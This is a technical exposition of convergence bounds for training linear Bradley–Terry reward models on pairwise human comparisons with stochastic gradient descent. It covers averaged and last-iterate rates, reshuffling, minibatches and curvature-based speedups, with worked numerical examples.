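# Convergence guarantees for training reward models on human comparisons with stochastic gradient descent

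## Reward models, comparisons and the maximum-likelihood target

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, that should be higher for responses people like better. Developers collect records of which of two responses a person preferred, then adjust the function's parameters until its scores fit the records. They usually do this with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters slightly after each record or small batch of records. A convergence guarantee is a theorem that bounds how much worse the model fits the records after a given number of steps than the best-fitting model does. Stating one requires a probability model of human choices, a loss function based on it, and an exact description of the training steps.

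A reward model is trained on a dataset of n comparisons, each recording two responses and which one a person preferred. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants saw a query with two responses side by side and chose on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, gave annotators three options: a win for either response, or a tie. The two items may also be trajectories, which are stretches of an agent's behaviour, and *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) distinguishes training on a fixed set of labelled trajectories from gathering labels while the agent learns. Language models now do some of the labelling. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models under human guidance matched the reference human labels more often than either unguided models or human annotators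 alone. Labels are noisy whether they come from people or models. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 75 comparisons after three days, they chose the same side 68.0% of the time, and human annotators in *TaP* agreed with one another on close to 80% of 300 samples.

Developers use the reward model to provide a training signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard sequence for a language model, in which developers fine-tune it on demonstrations, train a reward model on comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to make high-reward responses more likely. The language model is the policy, which maps a prompt to a probability distribution over responses. Because the learned reward is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, the last stage usually includes a penalty for moving far from the model's starting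 point. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, but they maximize a likelihood of the same form.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the logistic loss

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives every item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item i beats item j at pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reaches the form that reward modelling uses by writing each strength as the exponential of a reward, p = exp(r). Dividing numerator and denominator by the numerator then gives, for a prompt x and responses y and y′,

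P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)).

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

This assumption is convenient but fairly strong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a tractable likelihood, not as a claim that human values are literally scalar. The model also assumes that all annotators share one reward and are equally noisy, which is why some of the work that Liu and colleagues survey adds a reliability parameter for each annotator. Still, the model lets us estimate a reward difference from how consistently people answer. Suppose a person answers the same question twice, independently, and picks the stronger response with probability p each time. The two answers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of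 68% corresponds to p = 0.8, which gives a reward difference of log 4, or about 1.4. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the retest agreement was 73.9% for pairs first marked "much better" and 58.6% for pairs marked "slightly better", which correspond to differences of about 1.7 and 0.9. These figures are rough, since the pairs differ among themselves and people may remember their earlier answers.

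Most convergence proofs start from a linear reward, r(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a vector of d features and θ is the vector of parameters to learn. In a language model, φ is typically the hidden state at the end of the response (4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B, according to Liu and colleagues) and θ holds the weights of a small output layer. Real training usually changes the layers that produce φ as well. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) acknowledges this and holds φ fixed to simplify the analysis.

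We assume that feature vectors have length at most 1, as Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) also do in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, and that the parameter vector θ has length at most W, the radius. The feature difference z = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′) then has length at most 2, so the predicted reward difference θᵀz, called the margin, lies between −2W and 2W.

Let s be +1 if the person preferred the first response and −1 if the second. Since 1 − σ(m) = σ(−m), the model gives the recorded preference a probability of σ(sθᵀz) in either case. The logistic loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities over the dataset:

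L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−sᵢθᵀzᵢ)).

Minimizing the logistic loss amounts to logistic regression on feature differences. The maximum-likelihood reward, with parameters θ̂, has the lowest logistic loss of all rewards within radius W. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) uses the same kind of constrained estimate.

A single pair of responses shows what the target looks like. Suppose annotators compare the pair ten times and the first response wins nine. Writing δ for the reward difference, the loss is −0.9 log σ(δ) − 0.1 log σ(−δ), and its derivative is σ(δ) − 0.9. Setting this to zero gives σ(δ) = 0.9, so

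δ = log(0.9/0.1) = log 9 ≈ 2.2.

If the first of two responses wins nine of ten comparisons, the fitted reward difference δ is the log-odds of those wins, log 9 ≈ 2.20. The average loss there is 0.325, compared with log 2 ≈ 0.693 for a model that scores both responses equally. The radius W must be large enough to allow this δ. If the feature difference has length 2 and W = 1, δ cannot exceed 2, so the constrained estimate of δ is 2. If the first response had won all ten comparisons, the loss would keep falling as δ grew, and without a radius no finite maximum-likelihood reward would exist. The same happens with any separable dataset, meaning one that some linear reward orders without mistakes.

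### Gradient, curvature and convexity

For one comparison, put m = sθᵀz and f(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)). Differentiating gives

f′(m) = −exp(−m)/(1 + exp(−m)) = −σ(−m).

The derivative of m with respect to θ is sz, so by the chain rule the gradient of the loss on that comparison is

g = −σ(−sθᵀz) · s z.

The factor σ(−sθᵀz) is the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not occur. The gradient from a comparison is therefore close to zero when the model confidently predicted the correct outcome, and nearly as long as z when it confidently predicted the wrong one. Since the factor is below 1 and z has length at most 2, each comparison's gradient has length at most 2.

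A second differentiation gives

f″(m) = σ(m)σ(−m) = 1/(2 + exp(m) + exp(−m)).

This takes the same value at m and −m, so the label drops out, and the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) of the full loss is

∇²L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ σ(θᵀzᵢ)σ(−θᵀzᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ.

For any direction v, the product vᵀ∇²L(θ)v is an average of the squares (vᵀzᵢ)² with positive weights, so it cannot be negative and the loss is convex. Any local minimum within the radius is therefore also a global minimum there. This argument requires the margin to be linear in θ. In a neural network, the margin is a nonlinear function of the parameters, which adds a term to the Hessian that can have either sign, so convexity generally fails.

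The weights in the Hessian have limits on both sides. They are largest at a margin of zero, where they equal 1/4. They are smallest at the edge of the permitted range, where the margin is 2W or −2W, and the value there is the curvature constant

κ = 1/(2 + exp(2W) + exp(−2W)).

The comparison covariance is Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ. In every direction, the curvature of the loss is at least κ times that of Σ and at most a quarter of that of Σ. Each z has length at most 2, so the curvature never exceeds 1. The lower bound weakens quickly as the radius W grows, with κ falling from about 0.105 at W = 1 to about 0.000045 at W = 5. Zhu and colleagues derive the same constant in their appendix, but the exponent in their main lemma is half as large. This appears to be a slip, because their proof allows margins up to twice the product of feature length and radius.

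Liu and colleagues arrive at the same matrix from statistics, where σ(θᵀz)σ(−θᵀz)zzᵀ is the Fisher information of one comparison, which measures how precisely the parameters can be estimated from it. A comparison is informative when the two responses have clearly different features and the outcome is uncertain.

### Why only reward differences are identified

The loss depends on rewards only through differences between two responses to the same prompt, so adding a quantity c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x changes none of the predicted probabilities. Chen and colleagues state formally that two rewards that differ by such a prompt-dependent shift have identical likelihoods on any dataset. More data of the same kind therefore cannot remove the ambiguity. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that the estimated reward converges to the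 true one as comparisons accumulate, but only up to an additive constant. If a response to one prompt scores 3 and a response to another prompt scores 1, the scores are thus no evidence that the first response is better.

For a linear reward, the unidentified directions are those v with vᵀzᵢ = 0 for every comparison, or equivalently Σv = 0. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1), so the first parameter never enters the loss and could take any value. A direction can be unidentified because its feature is the same for every response to a given prompt, as here, or because nobody compared responses that differ in it, and new comparisons can identify the direction only in the second case.

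The data constrain the scale of the reward, provided that the slope of the logistic function is fixed in advance. For example, doubling all rewards raises a predicted win rate of 0.9 to about 0.99. If annotators share an unknown reliability β that multiplies the rewards, the data identify only the product of β and the reward.

### Stochastic gradient descent

Computing the full gradient of L means going through all n comparisons. Stochastic gradient descent replaces it with the gradient on one comparison picked at random. Training begins at some θ₁, often zero. At step t the algorithm draws a comparison uniformly from the dataset, computes its gradient gₜ at the current parameters and sets

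θₜ₊₁ = Π(θₜ − ηgₜ).

Here η > 0 is the step size, and Π projects onto the ball of radius W. The projection leaves a vector u unchanged if its length is at most W and otherwise shrinks it to Wu/‖u‖, the nearest point of the ball. Each gₜ may point well away from the full gradient ∇L(θₜ), but its average over the random draw is exactly ∇L(θₜ), and the proofs rely on this property.

With a constant step size the parameters keep jittering around the minimum. The simplest guarantees therefore apply to the averaged iterate, the mean of the parameters visited over T steps:

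θ̄ = (1/T)(θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_T).

Because L is convex, L(θ̄) is at most the average of the losses L(θ₁), …, L(θ_T), so an upper bound on that average also applies to L(θ̄). Standard bounds of this type shrink in proportion to 1/√T.

Actual training differs from this scheme. Developers average the gradient over a minibatch of comparisons, and they commonly shuffle the dataset and work through it in order instead of making a new draw at each step. A pass, or epoch, uses every comparison once. Lambert reports that developers most commonly train for a single pass to avoid overfitting.

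### Three meanings of "suboptimality"

Papers on this subject use "suboptimality" for three quantities that behave quite differently.

The optimization gap, L(θ̄) − L(θ̂), is the trained model's loss on the dataset minus that of the maximum-likelihood reward. Its definition does not involve the true reward, and more steps with a suitable step size reduce it. Zhu and colleagues note in a parenthesis in their proof that using a model whose loss is within ε of the minimum introduces an additive ε term.

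Chen and colleagues also describe naive maximum likelihood as suboptimal for reward estimation. This concerns the statistical error, the distance between the maximum-likelihood reward and the true reward, which exists because the dataset is finite. Further optimization on the same comparisons does not remove it. If θ* denotes the true parameters, a common measure of this error is the square root of (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ̂ − θ*). This equals the root-mean-square error in the reward differences of the compared pairs, so it does not measure error in directions that the comparisons leave unidentified.

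In reinforcement learning, the term describes how far a policy's true reward falls below that of the best policy. Zhu and colleagues average this shortfall over prompts, whereas *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* uses the largest shortfall on any prompt.

The pair with nine wins in ten shows how much the three quantities can differ. Suppose the first response's true win probability is 0.8, so that nine wins in ten has a probability of about 27%. The true reward difference is log 4 ≈ 1.39 and the maximum-likelihood difference is log 9 ≈ 2.20, so the statistical error is 0.81. If training stops early at a difference of 1.8, the optimization gap is only 0.008, and the partly trained model is closer to the truth than the maximum-likelihood reward is. A policy that picks the higher-scoring response chooses correctly under either model, so it loses no reward.

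A policy can perform poorly even when the reward model's optimization gap is zero. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which all comparisons but one involve the same two. A policy that maximizes the exact maximum-likelihood reward loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average, however large n is.

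## Deriving the basic bound for a linear reward

The optimization gap L(θ̄) − L(θ̂) depends on training length and step size, and a short calculation bounds it for a linear reward. Theoretical papers on preference learning often skip this calculation. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal et al., 2024) also assumes bounded features and parameters, but derives its main statistical results for an oracle that fits the reward exactly. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Du, Winnicki et al., 2024) likewise has its linear algorithm compute the exact maximum-likelihood reward, though it uses projected, averaged stochastic gradient descent elsewhere in the algorithm to estimate the long-run value of actions.

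Suppose training starts at θ₁ = 0 and takes T steps, each on a comparison drawn uniformly and with replacement from a fixed dataset. With the constant step size η = W/(2√T), the averaged iterate satisfies

E[L(θ̄)] − L(θ̂) ≤ 2W/√T.

The expectation E averages over the random draws, while the dataset stays fixed. Neither the number of comparisons n nor the number of features d appears in the bound.

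### One update by hand

Take W = 5 and T = 10,000, so that η = 5/200 = 0.025. Let the first response have features (0.8, 0) and the second (0, 0.6), which gives z = (0.8, −0.6), and suppose the person preferred the first response, so s = +1. At θ₁ = 0 the model gives each outcome a probability of one half. The gradient is

g₁ = −0.5 × (0.8, −0.6) = (−0.4, 0.3),

and the update gives

θ₂ = (0, 0) − 0.025 × (−0.4, 0.3) = (0.01, −0.0075).

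This vector has length 0.0125, far below the radius of 5, so the projection leaves it unchanged. The predicted reward difference rises from 0 to 0.0125, and the probability of the recorded preference rises from 0.5 to about 0.503.

Suppose that the maximum-likelihood parameters are θ̂ = (1, −0.5). The update reduces the squared distance to θ̂ from 1.25 to about 1.223. If the person had preferred the second response, the step would have gone the opposite way and the squared distance would have risen to about 1.278. A single step can therefore move away from θ̂, but the proof shows that the average step moves towards it whenever the current loss exceeds the minimum by more than 2η.

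### The derivation

The squared distance ‖θₜ − θ̂‖² starts at W² or less and cannot become negative, so if a high loss forces it to fall on average, the loss cannot stay high for many steps. This argument is standard, and Shamir and Zhang (2012) begin their proofs in *Stochastic Gradient Descent for Non-smooth Optimization* with the same expansion.

**Projection.** The maximum-likelihood parameters lie inside the ball of radius W, and projecting onto a ball never increases the distance to a point inside it. Therefore

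‖θₜ₊₁ − θ̂‖² ≤ ‖θₜ − ηgₜ − θ̂‖² = ‖θₜ − θ̂‖² − 2ηgₜᵀ(θₜ − θ̂) + η²‖gₜ‖².

If θ̂ lay outside the ball, the projection could push the parameters away from θ̂. Without the projection, the first inequality becomes an equality, so the bound also covers training without projection, as long as the reward we compare against has parameter length at most W. The projection matters later, in a proof that requires every θₜ to stay near θ̂.

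The features have length at most 1, so each gradient has length at most 2 and the last term is at most 4η². If features had length up to B, gradients could have length 2B and the final bound would be 2BW/√T, where 2BW is the largest reward difference the model can express. Rescaling the features doesn't change this bound if the parameters are rescaled to match. For example, a hidden state with 4,096 entries of size about 1 has length 64, but dividing the features by 64 and multiplying the parameters by 64 leaves every reward and the product BW unchanged.

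With no limit on feature length, one outlying comparison could move the parameters from one side of the ball to the other. The bound in expectation can still hold with a few long vectors, because Shamir and Zhang only require the mean squared gradient length to be at most some G². With a step size of W/(G√T), the bound becomes GW/√T. For comparisons, G² can be the average squared length of z. If the two responses in a typical pair have similar features and this average is 0.25, the bound is a quarter of its worst-case value.

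When comparisons are drawn uniformly at random, gₜ is an unbiased estimate of ∇L(θₜ) given the current parameters, so taking expectations replaces gₜᵀ(θₜ − θ̂) with ∇L(θₜ)ᵀ(θₜ − θ̂). This step fails if a developer draws some comparisons more often than others, such as those that annotators marked "much better". The average gradient is then the gradient of a loss that gives those comparisons more weight, and training approaches the minimum of that loss instead of the minimum of L.

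**Convexity.** A convex function lies above each of its tangents, so

∇L(θₜ)ᵀ(θₜ − θ̂) ≥ L(θₜ) − L(θ̂).

If the loss is not convex, a step against the gradient may lead away from θ̂ even when the loss is high. This can happen when the reward model is a neural network, so the proof then needs an extra argument that the loss is nearly convex around the starting point.

Putting these lines together gives, for every step,

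2η E[L(θₜ) − L(θ̂)] ≤ E‖θₜ − θ̂‖² − E‖θₜ₊₁ − θ̂‖² + 4η².

When we add up the T inequalities, each distance except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The first is at most W² because training starts at zero, and the last enters with a minus sign, so we can drop it. Dividing by 2ηT leaves

(1/T) Σₜ E[L(θₜ) − L(θ̂)] ≤ W²/(2ηT) + 2η.

The left side is the average gap over the iterates. By convexity, it is also an upper bound on the gap of the averaged iterate. This step can fail in a nonconvex problem, because the average of two parameter vectors with low loss can have high loss.

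The term W²/(2ηT) comes from the distance between the starting point, zero, and θ̂, and it falls as the step size grows. The term 2η comes from the noise in single comparisons and rises with the step size. The two terms are equal at η = W/(2√T), where each is W/√T, and their sum is the bound 2W/√T.

### What the bound amounts to

For W = 5 the bound is 10/√T, which is 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after a million. Training starts from a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693, because the initial model assigns probability one half to every comparison. The bound exceeds 0.693 for the first 208 steps, so it does not guarantee any improvement over the initial model during that time. A loss gap of 0.1 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the recorded preferences is about 90% of its value under the maximum-likelihood reward, and a gap of 0.01 means about 99%.

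By this bound, reaching a gap of ε takes 4W²/ε² steps, so each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many steps, and doubling the radius takes four times as many. Kornowski and Shamir (2026), in *Gradient Descent's Last Iterate is Often (slightly) Suboptimal*, note that no gradient-based method can beat the order 1/√T on every convex loss with bounded gradients. The logistic loss also has curvature, which this class does not require and which can give faster rates.

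### A guarantee for a single run

Developers usually train a reward model once, but this bound covers only the average gap over many runs. The gap is never negative, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 100 times its mean with a probability of at most 1%. With W = 5 and a million steps, this only guarantees a gap below 1 with 99% probability. That guarantee is too weak to be useful, because 1 is more than log 2 (about 0.69), the loss of a model that gives every response the same reward.

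A martingale argument does much better. Instead of taking expectations, keep the noise as a separate term,

ξₜ = (∇L(θₜ) − gₜ)ᵀ(θₜ − θ̂).

The rest of the derivation is unchanged and gives

L(θ̄) − L(θ̂) ≤ 2W/√T + (1/T) Σₜ ξₜ.

Because sampling is unbiased, ξₜ has mean zero given everything before step t. The running sum of these terms is a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. Positive and negative terms tend to cancel, so the sum typically grows like √T.

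The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality makes this precise. If each term lies in an interval of length c given the past, the sum of T terms exceeds c√(T log(1/δ)/2) with probability at most δ. Here gₜ has length at most 2, and the projection keeps θₜ within 2W of θ̂. The product gₜᵀ(θₜ − θ̂) therefore lies between −4W and 4W, which gives c = 8W. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L(θ̄) − L(θ̂) ≤ (2W/√T)(1 + √(8 log(1/δ))).

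For δ = 0.01, the factor in brackets is about 7.1. With W = 5, the guarantee is 0.71 after 10,000 steps, which is no better than guessing, and 0.071 after a million.

An alternative is to train several times and keep the best result. By Markov's inequality, a run of 10,000 steps has a gap above 0.2 with probability at most one half, so seven independent runs all exceed 0.2 with probability below 1%. A single run of 70,000 steps, the same total, only guarantees 0.27. Harvey, Liaw and colleagues (2018), in *Tight analyses for non-smooth stochastic gradient descent*, warn that this approach is usually inefficient because picking the best run requires accurate estimates of the loss. That objection seems weaker for a linear reward on a dataset of moderate size, where computing the exact loss takes one pass over the data per run.

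### Constant and decaying steps

To use the step size W/(2√T), a developer has to fix the number of steps T in advance. Suppose W = 5 and the developer chooses η = 0.025, which is tuned for 10,000 steps, but trains for a million. The bound W²/(2ηT) + 2η is then 0.0505, about five times the 0.01 that a step size tuned for a million steps would give, and it stays above 0.05 however long training runs. Similarly, if a developer uses the step size tuned for a million steps but stops after 10,000, the bound is 0.505, about five times the 0.1 that η = 0.025 would give.

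Step sizes that shrink in proportion to 1/√t remove the need to know T in advance. We adapt the proof by dividing the inequality for step t by 2ηₜ before summing. The distances no longer cancel completely, but the projection keeps each of them at most 2W, so the remaining terms sum to at most (2W)²/(2η_T), where η_T is the last step size. With ηₜ = W/√(2t), the averaged iterate has an expected gap of at most 4√2·W/√T. This bound is about 2.8 times larger than the one for known T, but has the same order.

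### The last iterate

The guarantees so far concern the averaged iterate. In practice, people monitor and deploy the last iterate, as Ou, Paudice and Wang (2026) observe in *Nearly Tight Almost Sure Convergence Rates for the Last iterate of SGD*. The last iterate can have a high loss even when the average loss along the path is low.

Shamir and Zhang handle this by comparing later iterates with an earlier iterate instead of with θ̂. For steps ηₜ = W/√t, the same distance argument shows that the average expected loss of the last k + 1 iterates exceeds that of the earliest among them by at most 6W/√T. Dropping that earliest iterate therefore raises the average by at most 6W/(k√T). Start with the average over all iterates and drop the earliest one repeatedly until only the last remains. The increases add up to (6W/√T)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), and this sum grows like log T. After simplification, their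 theorem bounds the expected gap of the last iterate by

8W(2 + log T)/√T.

(The theorem as stated misprints the gradient condition, which should limit the gradient's mean squared length, as the setup does.) Kornowski and Shamir divide the step sizes by a further √(1 + log t) and obtain the bound 12W√((1 + log(T + 1))/(T + 1)). They also prove that no schedule chosen without knowledge of T can remove the remaining √(log T) for all convex losses with bounded gradients. Jain and co-authors showed in 2019 that a schedule that depends on T can remove it.

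Harvey and colleagues construct a loss for which the logarithm actually appears in the error. With steps of 1/√t, the loss rises at every one of the first T steps and ends at least log T/(32√T) above the minimum. Their construction needs as many dimensions as there are steps. *The Convergence Rate of SGD's Final Iterate* (2021) gives lower bounds for smaller dimensions d, in which log d replaces log T. For a reward model with 4,096 features, log d is 8.3, while log T is 13.8 for a million steps, so a limited number of features does not help much in the worst case.

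However, these constructions have kinks, while the logistic loss is smooth. Harvey and colleagues report that for smooth losses, existing analyses bound the last iterate's expected error at order 1/√T. The logarithm is therefore probably not a practical concern for linear reward models, although the bounds above with explicit constants still include it.

High-probability results for the last iterate are harder to prove because noise changes the distances between iterates, which in turn determine how much later noise matters. Harvey and colleagues prove a bound of order log T·log(1/δ)/√T using a new martingale inequality. Ou and colleagues prove nearly matching upper and lower bounds on almost sure convergence, which describes how a single run behaves if it continues forever. When gradients have heavy tails, developers can clip them by shortening any gradient that exceeds a set length. *On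 the Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped Gradient Methods* (2026) shows that the last iterate then matches the best known high-probability rate for the average iterate.

For a linear reward, keeping the average requires only one extra copy of θ and a small update at each step. Because the reward is linear in θ, the reward computed from the averaged parameters is exactly the mean of the rewards from all the visited models.

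### Shuffling the dataset

The line of the proof that relies on unbiased sampling fails if training code works through a shuffled dataset, often with a new shuffle for every pass. In a dataset of two comparisons, for example, the first draw of a pass determines the second. Mishchenko, Khaled and Richtárik (2020) point out in *Random Reshuffling* that, given the current parameters, the gradient is biased at every step after the first in a pass.

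They nevertheless prove convergence without projection for convex losses. For a loss with curvature at most 1, such as ours, their proof requires a step size of at most 1/(√2·n), which is a severe restriction. With ‖θ̂‖ = 5 and the largest permitted step, the main term of their bound is 17.7/K after K passes. This term falls below log 2 only after 26 passes, whereas most developers train reward models for one pass.

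Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling Dominates Stochastic Gradient Descent*, removed the dependence of the step size on n. The proof compares each pass with an imaginary pass in which two comparisons have swapped places, and with gradients of length at most 2 it gives a simple bound:

1. At position i of a pass, the comparisons not yet used are equally likely to come next, so they cause no bias. Bias can only come from the i − 1 comparisons already used.
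2. Swapping the comparison at position i with an earlier one changes a single earlier update, and moves the parameters by at most 4η.
3. The steps in between do not widen this difference. For step sizes up to 2, gradient steps on a convex loss with curvature at most 1 never push two points apart, and neither do projections.
4. A shift of 4η changes the loss on any comparison by at most 8η. Since less than half of the dataset has been used on average, the average bias is below 4η.

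The bound W²/(2ηT) + 2η thus becomes W²/(2ηT) + 6η. With the old step size W/(2√T), this equals 4W/√T, so shuffling at most doubles the bound. Liu's own theorem does not assume bounded gradients, and its unoptimized constants would give about 70W/√T here. Mishchenko and colleagues also list a 2019 bound of order 1/√T, by Nagaraj and co-authors, for projected reshuffling with bounded gradients.

For the few passes that reward models get, shuffling has the same worst-case order as sampling with replacement, and it has a better one only after many more passes. *Random Reshuffling for Smooth Convex Optimization* (Liu, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds for shuffling that match up to constants for step sizes up to 1/L, where L is the largest curvature. With tuned steps, shuffling has the better order once the number of passes exceeds about n‖θ̂‖²/σ*², where σ*² is the mean squared gradient length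 at θ̂. For n = 10,000 comparisons and ‖θ̂‖ = 5, this is at least 62,500 passes, since σ*² is at most 4.

Reshuffling the data before every pass may still have an advantage that the worst-case bound doesn't show. Mishchenko and colleagues ran regularized logistic regression, which has the same form as fitting a linear reward, on three public datasets. Reshuffling often did better than sampling with replacement, starting early in training. Shuffling once at the start worked almost as well, but keeping the data in its original order was much worse. A comparison dataset sorted by annotator or topic should therefore be shuffled at least once.

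For W = 5, the explicit bounds compare as follows.

| What the developer keeps, and how training runs | Bound on the expected gap | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, constant steps, with replacement | 2W/√T | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Average, constant steps, reshuffled | 4W/√T | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Average, steps W/√(2t), with replacement | 4√2·W/√T | 0.28 | 0.028 |
| Last iterate, steps W/√t, with replacement | 8W(2 + log T)/√T | 4.5 | 0.63 |
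| Last iterate, slightly faster decay, with replacement | 12W√((1 + log(T + 1))/(T + 1)) | 1.9 | 0.23 |

The figures for the last iterate are large because the proofs cover every convex loss with bounded gradients. These figures are not predictions of how a logistic loss behaves.

### Minibatches

The average gradient of a minibatch of b comparisons is still unbiased if the draws are uniform, and it still has length at most 2, so the bound 2W/√T holds with T as the number of updates. But T updates now process bT comparisons, so for a fixed number of comparisons processed, the basic bound is worse by a factor of √b. This happens because the proof doesn't use the fact that averaging reduces the gradient's noise.

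A small change to the proof fixes this. The mean squared length of the minibatch gradient equals ‖∇L(θₜ)‖² plus the variance of a single gradient divided by b. That variance is at most 4. If θ̂ lies strictly inside the ball, the full gradient vanishes there, and because the curvature is at most 1,

‖∇L(θₜ)‖² ≤ 2(L(θₜ) − L(θ̂)).

For η ≤ 1/2, the left side of the distance inequality can absorb this term. What remains is an average gap of at most W²/(ηT) + 4η/b. Choosing η = W√b/(2√T) gives

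E[L(θ̄)] − L(θ̂) ≤ 4W/√(bT).

The bound now depends only on the number of comparisons processed, bT. The condition η ≤ 1/2 limits the batch size to T/W². With W = 5 and a million comparisons processed, batches of up to 200 keep the bound at 0.02, and a batch size of 200 cuts the number of sequential updates from a million to 5,000. With larger batches, the step size cannot grow any further, so the travel term dominates. At b = 512, which leaves about 1,950 updates, the bound rises to about 0.03.

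Minibatches may help reshuffling even more. For strongly convex losses, Mishchenko and colleagues find that the noise term scales as 1/b for sampling with replacement and as 1/b² for reshuffling, where b is the batch size. Larger batches can therefore make reshuffling the faster method without reducing the step size.

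## When curvature gives a faster rate

The proof of the 2W/√T bound relies on the logistic loss lying above its tangents. Where the loss is curved, the gap grows with the squared distance from the point of tangency, and this can improve the rate from 1/√T to 1/T.

The loss curves only in directions in which the compared responses' features differ. Let λ be the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the comparison covariance Σ, which is the mean squared component of the feature differences along the least-covered of these directions. Training from zero never moves along the other, flat directions, because every gradient is a multiple of a feature difference and the projection only rescales the parameters. We can also choose θ̂ with no component in the flat directions, since removing such a component shortens θ̂ and leaves the loss unchanged. So only the remaining directions matter, and in those the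 curvature within the ball is at least μ = κλ.

### From 1/√T to 1/T

With this curvature, the tangent inequality from the basic proof gains a term:

∇L(θₜ)ᵀ(θₜ − θ̂) ≥ L(θₜ) − L(θ̂) + (μ/2)‖θₜ − θ̂‖².

The inequality for a single step then becomes

2ηₜE[L(θₜ) − L(θ̂)] ≤ (1 − μηₜ)E‖θₜ − θ̂‖² − E‖θₜ₊₁ − θ̂‖² + 4ηₜ².

Choose the step sizes ηₜ = 2/(μ(t + 1)), divide by 2ηₜ and multiply by t. Writing Dₜ for E‖θₜ − θ̂‖², this gives

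t·E[L(θₜ) − L(θ̂)] ≤ (μ/4)[t(t − 1)Dₜ − t(t + 1)Dₜ₊₁] + 4/μ.

Adding up the T inequalities cancels the distances as in the basic proof, which leaves at most 4T/μ on the right. The weights 1, 2, …, T add up to T(T + 1)/2, so the average of the parameters with these weights has an expected gap of at most

8/(μ(T + 1)).

Gaining one more decimal place of accuracy now takes ten times as many steps, instead of a hundred times as many. The drawback is that the bound includes the factor 1/μ, which contains 1/κ. The table shows how quickly κ falls as the radius grows. Its last column gives the number of steps after which the new bound is smaller than 2W/√T in the most favourable case, where all feature differences have length 2 and lie along one line, so that λ = 4.

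| Radius W | Most confident prediction allowed | κ | Steps until the 1/T bound is smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 90 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 800 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 18,000 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 19 million |
| 10 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ |

The number of steps also grows with the number of features. The eigenvalues of Σ add up to the mean squared length of the feature differences, which is at most 4, so with 4,096 informative directions λ is at most 4/4,096. The number of steps in the last column then grows by a factor of 4,096², or about 17 million, and reaches about 1.5 billion even for W = 1.

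### Geometric decay with full gradients

The gradient of a single comparison is not zero at θ̂, even when θ̂ lies inside the ball and the average gradient over all comparisons is zero there. Stochastic gradient descent therefore needs shrinking steps to remove the resulting noise from its iterates. Full gradients don't have this noise, so the step size can stay constant.

The curvature of the loss is at most 1, so a step size of 1 is safe. Take two points in the ball and apply the step θ − ∇L(θ) to both. The difference between the results is the original difference multiplied by I − H, where H is the average Hessian along the segment between the points. In the directions that matter, the eigenvalues of H lie between μ and 1, so the step shrinks the distance by a factor of 1 − μ or better. Projection does not increase it. Since a projected step leaves θ̂ where it is, we get

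‖θₜ₊₁ − θ̂‖ ≤ (1 − μ)‖θₜ − θ̂‖.

This is geometric decay, which the optimization literature calls linear convergence, though each step costs a full pass.

A weaker property than curvature in every direction can also produce geometric decay. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, or PL condition, requires that for some constant C > 0

½‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ C(L(θ) − L(θ̂))

at every θ. It rules out points where the loss is high but nearly flat. Without projection, a step of size 1 lowers the loss by at least ½‖∇L(θ)‖², so the gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − C or better. Curvature of at least μ implies the condition with C = μ, but the condition can also hold for functions that are not convex.

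### A published rate for reward learning

Nika and colleagues use the PL condition to prove one of the few convergence theorems stated for reward models. Their Theorem 5.1 covers full-gradient descent on a linear reward, with each iterate projected onto a ball of radius F (our W) and a step size of exp(−2F). After t steps, the squared error (θₜ − θ̂)ᵀΣ(θₜ − θ̂) is at most of order (1 − 1/n)^t.

Taken at face value, this rate is slow. With 50,000 comparisons, reducing the error a hundredfold takes log(100) × 50,000, or about 230,000, full passes, which requires 11.5 billion single-comparison gradients. With W = 5, the basic stochastic bound falls to a hundredth of the starting loss, log 2, after 2.1 million single-comparison steps, or 42 passes. The two results measure different errors, but the difference in computation is large enough that geometric decay offers no practical advantage here.

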